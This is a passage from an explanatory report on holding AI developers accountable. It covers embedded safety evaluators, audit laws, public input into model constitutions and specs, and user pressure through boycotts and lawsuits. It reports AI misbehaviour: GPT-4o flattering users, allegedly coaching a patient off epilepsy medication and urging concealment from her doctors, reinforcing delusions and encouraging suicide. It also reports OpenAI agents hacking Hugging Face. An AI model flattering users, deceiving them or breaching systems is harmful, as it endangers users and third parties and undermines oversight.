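OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's and says OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind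 of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

The rules on conversations would prevent the researcher who fears for the hospitals from asking Apollo's staff for a second opinion without her employer finding out. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

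OpenAI agreed not to hide data from Apollo merely because it looks bad, though it may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo a set of training records, readers would at least learn of the gap.

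Goodfire is harder to judge. It studies what happens inside a model as it runs, which few outsiders can do, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea, which is evidence of its independence.

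### When the law requires an audit

Each of these evaluators has access because a developer agreed to it, and the developer could decline to renew the agreement. A legal duty removes that choice. For example, a developer could not skip one of the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, even after a bad year.

California's auditor registry addresses how the public can tell a competent, independent auditor from one that favors developers. A registry doesn't by itself give auditors access to a developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

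The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. They may well do so, because working with outside evaluators is a much easier promise to keep than treating them like employees.

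Compulsory audits have weaknesses too. American law already required listed companies to have their accounts audited when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. In response, Congress passed a law in 2002 that banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditing laws will need similar rules if evaluators earn more from a developer for other work than for the audit.

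An annual audit would also be slow. It could establish that a developer had broken its own rules the previous spring, but a model like Astra could go from first warning to release between two audits. For now, the voluntary evaluators see more, and earlier. The hospital would be best off with both, since an embedded evaluator can notice a problem in time and a legal duty would make it harder for the company to dismiss her.

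### Can an evaluator hold a developer to account?

Evaluators are good at questioning a developer and judging its answers, which are two parts of accountability as Bovens defines it. METR can ask Anthropic for the evidence behind a claim and tell the public if the evidence is weak. But none of the announced arrangements lets an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. The developer also chooses the evaluator, which gives evaluators who want to be chosen again a reason to soften their criticism.

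Others must therefore impose any consequences. Transluce will give its complete findings, without redactions, to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, which has the power to halt a release. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This could help the committee a good deal, since it has no known staff of its own to investigate the company. A published report could also help California's attorney general in his suit against OpenAI.

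The people at risk have no part in choosing evaluators, and there is a reasonable case that they shouldn't. Airline passengers do not elect the people who investigate crashes. America's National Transportation Safety Board cannot order an airline to change anything, but it has a legal right to examine the wreckage, and the transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it sends him. People trust its findings because it has the expertise and because the airline under investigation did not select it. By that standard, OpenAI's say in who evaluates it matters far more than the hospital's lack of one.

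Expertise is a weaker reason to let evaluators choose the questions. METR can find out whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk patients should bear for the sake of an earlier release. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they didn't, but the head of computer security wanted to know how long hospitals would need to repair their systems before the model came out. She and other people at risk could propose some of the questions for experts to answer, but none of the arrangements announced so far gives them that role.

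## What happens when developers ask the public how models should behave?

AI developers sometimes ask the public questions, though mostly about how a chatbot should answer people. How a chatbot answers also matters to the hospital. If a criminal asks a model for software that would lock the hospital's computers, rules the developer wrote months earlier help determine whether the model refuses.

To include public opinion in a model's rules, a developer recruits participants, collects their statements or rankings, and combines them into a result. It then turns the result into written rules, trains a model on them, and measures whether the model behaves differently. Participants usually take part only by giving their statements or rankings.

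### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model writes two responses to the same request, and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. The training rewards responses like the one picked, so a different list should produce a different model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of the paid raters developers otherwise rely on.

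In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tested whether ordinary people could supply the principles a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample of 1,002 American adults, which was representative by age, gender, income and region but couldn't be balanced by race because the survey company didn't track it. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful, but it excluded people whom AI might still affect.

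The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Taiwan's government had earlier used it to help settle rules for ride-sharing. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants generally had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

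Moderation reduced the statements to 275. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything a constitution could not put into effect. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

### How Polis scores agreement

If the researchers had only counted votes, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every statement. Polis tries to prevent this by first sorting people into opinion groups. It places people who vote alike close together on a map, then divides the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

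Each statement then gets a score called group-aware consensus, or GAC. With two groups, the formula is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here s is the statement, and each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with it. A third group would add a third factor. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a single group that mostly disagrees can lower it, however large the other groups are.

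Polis estimates each probability by adding 1 to the number of "agree" votes and 2 to the total number of votes, then dividing the first figure by the second, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. If only two people have voted on a statement and both agreed, the estimate is 75% instead of 100%. With hundreds of votes, the adjustment hardly changes the estimate.

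Suppose group A has 700 people, group B has 300, and everyone votes on three invented statements:

| The AI should... | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total in favour | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take firm moral positions | 686 (98%) | 90 (30%) | 776 | 0.29 |
| keep its answers short | 525 (75%) | 225 (75%) | 750 | 0.56 |
| admit when it is unsure | 616 (88%) | 264 (88%) | 880 | 0.77 |

In a simple count, firm moral positions beat short answers by 776 votes to 750. Under GAC, short answers score almost twice as high as firm moral positions, because the 300 people in group B count for as much as the 700 in group A. The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was about 0.723, so only the statement about admitting uncertainty would have been included. To reach that score, a statement needs about 85% support in both groups, or about 72% in one group if the other is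 unanimous.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is too harsh on the formula, which would have blocked the firm moral positions despite their 776 supporters. But the formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 50 of the 700 people in group A were blind, and all 50 rejected a statement that everyone else in group A accepted. If 95% of group B also accepted it, the statement would score 0.88 and pass easily.

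The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. Support of 88% in every group gives a score of 0.77 with two groups but 0.53 with five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the choice of clustering method can change the results significantly.

### From statements to a trained model

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people did the merging separately and then settled their differences, which reduced the influence of any one of them. All the principles had equal weight, and the researchers left the model to handle conflicts between them.

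About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, easily understood answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what a model should avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding, compared with 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 85.2%. The public rules therefore had almost no effect on capability.

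The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers asked questions without giving the model enough information to answer them, then checked whether it fell back on a stereotype. For example, they might ask which of two people is bad with computers after telling the model only that one is older. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

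Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage for the standard model on harmlessness but label the same scores "harmfulness" elsewhere, so that result deserves little weight. More surprisingly, the public model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's preference for impartiality led the model to decline political questions more often, so people may want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions.

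These tests compare the models' general behaviour and don't show whether the public model follows each of its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted more than a year after the experiment that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles. With only one model for each constitution, it is also hard to tell how much slightly different wording would have changed the scores.

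When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is good evidence that the public influenced a product, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent such a specific origin. But it was one principle out of dozens, and Anthropic chose which one to take.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

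OpenAI's first attempt, in May 2023, was to offer outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It said at the outset that the results were not meant to bind its decisions for the time being. The teams tried methods such as AI-assisted online deliberation, and in early 2024 OpenAI announced a "collective alignment" team to build on their work.

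By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it published the results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). The study compared participants' preferences with the company's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices, but they didn't read the Model Spec or propose rules for it. Ranking is easier than drafting a principle, and it shows what people want in a particular case, where people who all favour "honesty" may still disagree. But OpenAI chose the requests and generated the responses, so it also determined which disagreements the study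 could find.

To compare the participants' rankings with the Model Spec, the company had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses in the order the document seemed to require. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

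The 80% figure probably overstates the public's agreement with the Model Spec somewhat. A sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" supports several rankings, so the study measured agreement with one model's reading of the text. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had earlier trained on human preference data, which likely affected that reading.

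### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI looked for possible amendments in two ways. A model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the comments of a million people.

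OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, products already in development and dangers that participants could not see. The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change rules that override what users and outside developers ask for. It did not check with the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

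OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change and the two main refusals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) is consistent with it, but both are based on OpenAI's own account.

| Proposal | Participants' view | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say more clearly when models may write political content | The study found a gap between their preferences and the old text | Adopted new wording that allows content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | To clarify the existing rule |
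| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many were in favour | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | A large share were in favour | Postponed | It needed more research and product work to do this safely |

The adopted change was modest because the old text already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. But the link between the survey and the new sentence is easier to trace than in most claims of public influence, because OpenAI published the data and explained how it developed its proposals.

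The decision on erotica did not last. Seven weeks after publishing the study, OpenAI announced adult mode, which it later shelved. The survey probably didn't cause the announcement, since OpenAI already intended to allow erotica for adults at some point. But the survey favoured the idea, the company's well-being council advised against it a few months later, and OpenAI was free to follow either.

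The survey participants and the council had also considered different questions. OpenAI notes that participants judged responses in isolation and could say they wanted erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Those were two of the dangers the council raised. Support might have been lower if OpenAI had described these dangers to participants first, but nobody knows by how much.

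### What the companies asked in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI returned to its 2025 participants' answers. The participants had also rated criteria for what a good response to each request should do or avoid, on a scale from minus 10 to plus 10, and some had written their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned this material into about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request.

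One request came from an imaginary manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection while keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The short version omits both. Under it, the model should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage men-only job advertisements. These instructions are sensible, but they leave out the disagreement about whether the model should tell the manager he is wrong to discriminate.

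Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version also favours the most common views in the sample, because it keeps the criteria with the highest average ratings. Averaging doesn't protect smaller opinion groups the way Polis does.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, some of them new to the project, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about three-quarters of the comparisons. OpenAI offers the scores as a way to diagnose differences between how models behave and what people want. It has not promised to follow the criteria, and it stresses that they are the participants' views, not its own.

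Neither company has given the public a role in approving its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that any employee may propose a change and that people from many departments approve the final text. It also says public feedback has led to "many changes" since 2024 but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how important they were.

Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists five employees, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors, and thanks external reviewers. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document doesn't establish who must approve changes to it. Anthropic has also talked with clergy, philosophers, lawyers and others, and hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution.

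Anthropic made its widest invitation to the public on 9 July 2026, when *Inviting hard questions* (2026) asked anyone to send the company their hardest questions about AI, including its effects on jobs, families and society. The company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. It promised to report publicly on the specific actions it was taking in response and to admit where it might fall short.

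Unlike the earlier surveys, that promise makes Anthropic somewhat answerable. The invitation isn't limited to chatbot behaviour, so the head of computer security could ask how much warning hospitals will get before the next release. But in the announcement, Anthropic sets no deadline for replying and doesn't promise to reply to each person who writes. If it reported on schools and scientific research but ignored her question, she could object only in public.

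### Who kept control, and over what?

The public had most freedom in the two Anthropic exercises, where people could use their own words. In all of them, the company or its research partner decided what happened to those words afterwards:

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study | Anthropic's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could discuss | A chatbot's behaviour, in their own statements | Responses that OpenAI had generated | Any question about AI |
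| Who took part | American adults familiar with generative AI | English readers in 19 countries | Anyone who writes in |
| Who edited the result | Researchers from Anthropic and its partner | OpenAI's researchers and models | Anthropic |
| Who decided whether to use it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |

None of these exercises asked participants to decide whether a company should train, release or pause a model. OpenAI consulted the public on the Model Spec, but decisions about release fall under a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into governance decisions, and that their experiment could do harm by distracting from it.

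The method makes it difficult to ask about release, because the researchers have to turn the public's statements into principles for choosing between two responses. They could easily do this with "The AI should never help anyone attack a hospital." They would presumably have removed "Anthropic should give hospitals two months' warning" as irrelevant, as they did the statement about reporting crimes, because no response from a chatbot can postpone its own release.

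A developer could still ask the public about release in advance. It could explain the drawbacks of a delay, ask how much notice hospitals and power companies should normally get, and put the answer in its safety framework. Participants would not need to know anything secret about the next model. Recruiting 1,000 people while executives are deciding on a particular model would be impractical, especially if the decision takes only four weeks and depends on confidential test results.

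### Can consultation serve as cover?

Critics warned of this danger before either company had asked the public about its chatbots. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) called it "participation-washing" and distinguished three things that people call participation. The first is labour, often unpaid and done unknowingly, as when a website makes visitors label photographs to prove they are human. The second is a short consultation in which people give their views. The third, and most demanding, is a long-term partnership with the people affected. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes communities in such partnerships helping to determine whether a model should exist at all.

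The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI were consultations, which are in the middle of Arnstein's ladder. Sloane and colleagues accept that a consultation can be useful if its organisers design it for a specific context and find the right people. They also describe how it can become a performance, as when some cities require workshops with residents before approving a building project and experts hold them without taking the residents' needs into account.

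Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, share much of this concern, although six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind. They recall that British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and used this appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. They worry that companies will use participation in AI as a substitute for democratic government and regulation, or use participants' views to support aims the companies had already chosen.

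OpenAI opened its 2025 report by saying that no single person or institution "should define how an ideal AI should behave for everyone", but then described a process in which OpenAI made the final decision on every change. A reader who saw only the opening could easily think the public had more power than it did.

The measured results are the best evidence against the critics' view. Anthropic would not have needed to train a second model if it wanted only good publicity, and it took some risk in doing so, since the public's version turned out to be less biased than its own. Anthropic and its partner also released their data and code, so others can check how the researchers edited the statements. OpenAI published which proposals it refused and why, which is more than most advisory panels get. Participants gained no power over the companies, but their input changed a few rules, and critics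 can now argue about specific choices.

Those refusals also suggest that more public power would not always make AI safer. Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more political targeting and erotica than it did, and the company had a respectable case for refusing. Tailored political messages, for instance, are aimed at people other than the user who requests them. The hospital has a similar reason to be wary of surveys that ask people what they want from a chatbot, because it needs protection from what other users might request.

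## What can users change by complaining, leaving or suing?

Users can complain, cancel a subscription or go to court without waiting for a developer to survey them, and executives notice each action for a different reason.

Executives see some complaints as statistics, because ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and OpenAI tracks how people respond to a new model. Complaints on social media can bring bad publicity, especially if journalists report them. When users leave, the company loses revenue. A lawsuit costs the company legal fees and perhaps damages. It can also expose what the company knew, because each side must give the other relevant documents before a trial.

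### Why one subscriber hardly matters

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, so OpenAI loses $240 a year if she leaves. Free users pay nothing and use computing power, so the company may save money when they leave.

Suppose instead that a bank pays $30 a month for each of 50,000 employees. Its contract is worth $18 million a year, as much as 75,000 individual subscriptions, and the bank can cancel without having to coordinate with other customers. It can also negotiate, for example by asking for notice before a model changes. Its threat to leave is weaker if it has built its software around one model and would need months to replace it.

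Large customers don't always want more caution. In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on safety limits to the Pentagon's use of Claude. The government, which can do a developer more damage than most customers can, responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering agencies to remove its products. Anthropic challenged both measures in court as retaliation for protected speech, according to thezvi's *AI #159*.

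### OpenAI withdrew a model that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. In one, it congratulated somebody for stopping their medication. AI researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in May that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another training signal that limited sycophancy. People who tried the update before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

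Users' complaints helped to end the model's flattery, which their own feedback had helped to cause. People may enjoy a flattering answer to their own question and see the danger only when they read one given to someone else. The complaints were probably a large part of why OpenAI reversed the update so quickly, since it had only just decided to release it. But its staff were also reviewing the model that weekend and say they saw the problem themselves. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, which should protect people who never complained.

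### Users got GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in less than 6% of cases, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o, so the change made ChatGPT safer in at least this respect.

Many users were furious when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal. This is unusually clear evidence that users changed a decision, because OpenAI had just presented GPT-5 as the better model and had no other obvious reason to bring back the old one.

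The users who complained could judge only what GPT-4o had done for them, and someone whose delusions it encouraged might well have been among its strongest defenders. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded that AI companies adopt stronger safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Their letter referred to at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

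OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company did not give in. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users were on the free plan and couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April.

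OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of low use, though by then it also faced several lawsuits over the model's behaviour. The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died the day before the retirement, has since sued too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their claim that GPT-4o planned how she would stop taking her epilepsy medicine and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. The allegations are unproven. If OpenAI had kept to its August 2025 decision to withdraw GPT-4o, she could not have used it in ChatGPT that winter, though another model might have given similar advice.

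### The boycott over military work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, hours after the government turned against Anthropic. A campaign called QuitGPT, which had begun earlier over Greg Brockman's political donations, urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

The best independent figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates that American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. It estimates that American downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day. These one-day changes don't measure how many customers OpenAI lost, because someone can delete the app and keep a subscription, or install Claude and use both.

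The QuitGPT campaign claimed within about two weeks that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. That count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the campaign, and nobody checked how many left. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time. The share of revenue lost could have been larger, because far fewer people paid for subscriptions, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

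On 2 March Altman announced new wording in the contract, which barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, which had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Critics replied that "intentionally" still left room for surveillance that the government could call accidental.

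Altman's remark suggests that public anger mattered. But OpenAI staff and outside lawyers criticised the contract in the same few days, so it is hard to tell how much the cancellations contributed. OpenAI kept the contract, which most of the boycotters had objected to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They say ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o despite knowing the dangers. According to Greenbot's *ChatGPT gave teen suicide instructions before his death, lawsuit claims*, the Raines asked for damages and for orders requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm.

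The complaint also made public information that no user could have seen. Orlins recounts in *Objection* that it alleges OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If this is right, the company could detect the danger but had not arranged for anyone to act on it.

OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the suit and introduced them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the system detects acute distress. The suit probably caused much of this, given the timing and the close match with what the family had asked for. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and heavy press coverage pushed the company in the same direction. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but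 relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health a month later.

The controls depend on a parent setting them up. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died in April 2026, almost seven months after the controls launched. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe for them. It is not clear whether his parents had linked an account to his.

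In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Other users and families had filed seven more suits against OpenAI earlier that month, and Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, thought these could become a mass action like those against drug manufacturers.

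California courts have since grouped many of these cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one suit joined a dozen others with similar claims, and the Raines' case is presumably among them. Grouping spares the families separate arguments over the same documents but can delay each trial. No verdict or settlement in the Raines' case had become public by early December 2026, so OpenAI changed its product long before any court decided whether it had to.

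State officials have also drawn on the families' cases. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 cite wrongful-death suits in their complaints, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman defended the company by pointing to safeguards including the parental controls, a concession the families had probably helped to win.

### Suing over loss of control

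Injury suits normally come after someone has been hurt, but in autumn 2026 several plaintiffs asked judges to act before AI agents caused a much larger disaster.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 November Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. None of these plaintiffs claims that an AI agent attacked it. Hugging Face, which was attacked, is not part of LASST's suit.

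Both suits use California's Unfair Competition Law, the ban on unfair business practices that Bonta also invoked against OpenAI. To sue under it, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it spent staff time and resources dealing with OpenAI's incident (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). The four nonprofits say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

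California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case where a doctors' association had used staff time to oppose a policy of the insurer Aetna. The court held that such spending can count if it serves the organisation's existing mission and is not part of preparing the lawsuit, so only paying lawyers would not be enough. A group that wrote guidance for schools on rogue agents might qualify.

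The plaintiffs must then show that the practice was unlawful or unfair, which they can do by citing other laws, such as California's law against hacking in LASST's case. The four nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policies on safe AI and on protecting computers from intruders. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

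State officials have made related demands in their own suits. They don't have to show that they lost money themselves:

| Who sued | Whose harm | Main legal claims | What they want for future models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Its own costs, after a break-in at another company | Hacking and unfair competition | An order to stop OpenAI's agents hacking again |
| Four nonprofits | Their own diverted resources, and danger to the public | Unfair competition, based partly on public nuisance | No systems more capable than each company's current best |
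| Florida | Its residents, including children | Deceptive practices and public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without safeguards that a third party has approved |
| Eight other states | Their residents, including teenagers | Consumer protection and public nuisance | No self-improving OpenAI models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |

Florida's case began in June as a complaint about ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September, after the break-ins, the state asked for limits on new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled on the request. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) describes the eight states' demand on self-improving models.

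LASST probably has the easier case to prove, because a judge can examine what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). It also says it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). A judge might decide that those steps make a court order unnecessary.

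The four nonprofits rely more on what the companies have said about themselves. Their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, alleges that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems". They also cite a warning in one of Anthropic's filings that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The warning is a good argument for acting early, because a company can't pay for a disaster on that scale, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

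But freezing five companies is a lot to ask of one judge, who would also have to decide what counts as "more capable" when a model might be worse than its predecessor at chemistry and better at hacking. The companies may also argue that elected politicians should make such decisions, as OpenAI did in 2025 against a Hawaii resident who sued to keep ChatGPT out of his state until the company proved it safe (Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). A class action asked for a temporary freeze in 2023 (Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*), but OpenAI continued to release models.

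By early December, no judge had ordered any developer to stop. Even without such an order, the plaintiffs in the November suit can ask for internal risk estimates and messages about past incidents if the judge lets the case proceed.

### Which harms can users notice and punish?

Users are best at punishing problems they can see for themselves. They noticed the flattering update within days and the missing model within hours. They are much worse at noticing a harm that changes their own judgement, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, so relatives often discover the harm afterwards and sue.

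Some victims never chose to use the chatbot that harmed them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate could sue because there was an identifiable victim, a known user and a record of his conversations. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the estate's pending suit was not enough reason to dismiss a separate one over Soelberg's own death.

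The hospital would have a harder time. A criminal who used a model to attack it would be satisfied with the model and wouldn't complain. The hospital might never learn which model he had used. If it found out, it would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack. Before an attack, the hospital could complain about the danger like anyone else, but few users would notice a risk that hadn't affected them.

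Customers' interests can conflict with the hospital's. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that slower progress reduces the value of what they pay for. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself. Their lawyer says he fears private agreements between AI companies could lead to disaster.

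Still, a subscriber can calculate the harm she claims from her monthly fee, whereas the hospital would struggle to estimate its loss from an attack that may never happen. If a developer delayed a model by two months so hospitals could repair their systems, its customers would notice at once, and some might leave for a rival.

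## What can campaigners achieve through publicity, ratings and shareholders?

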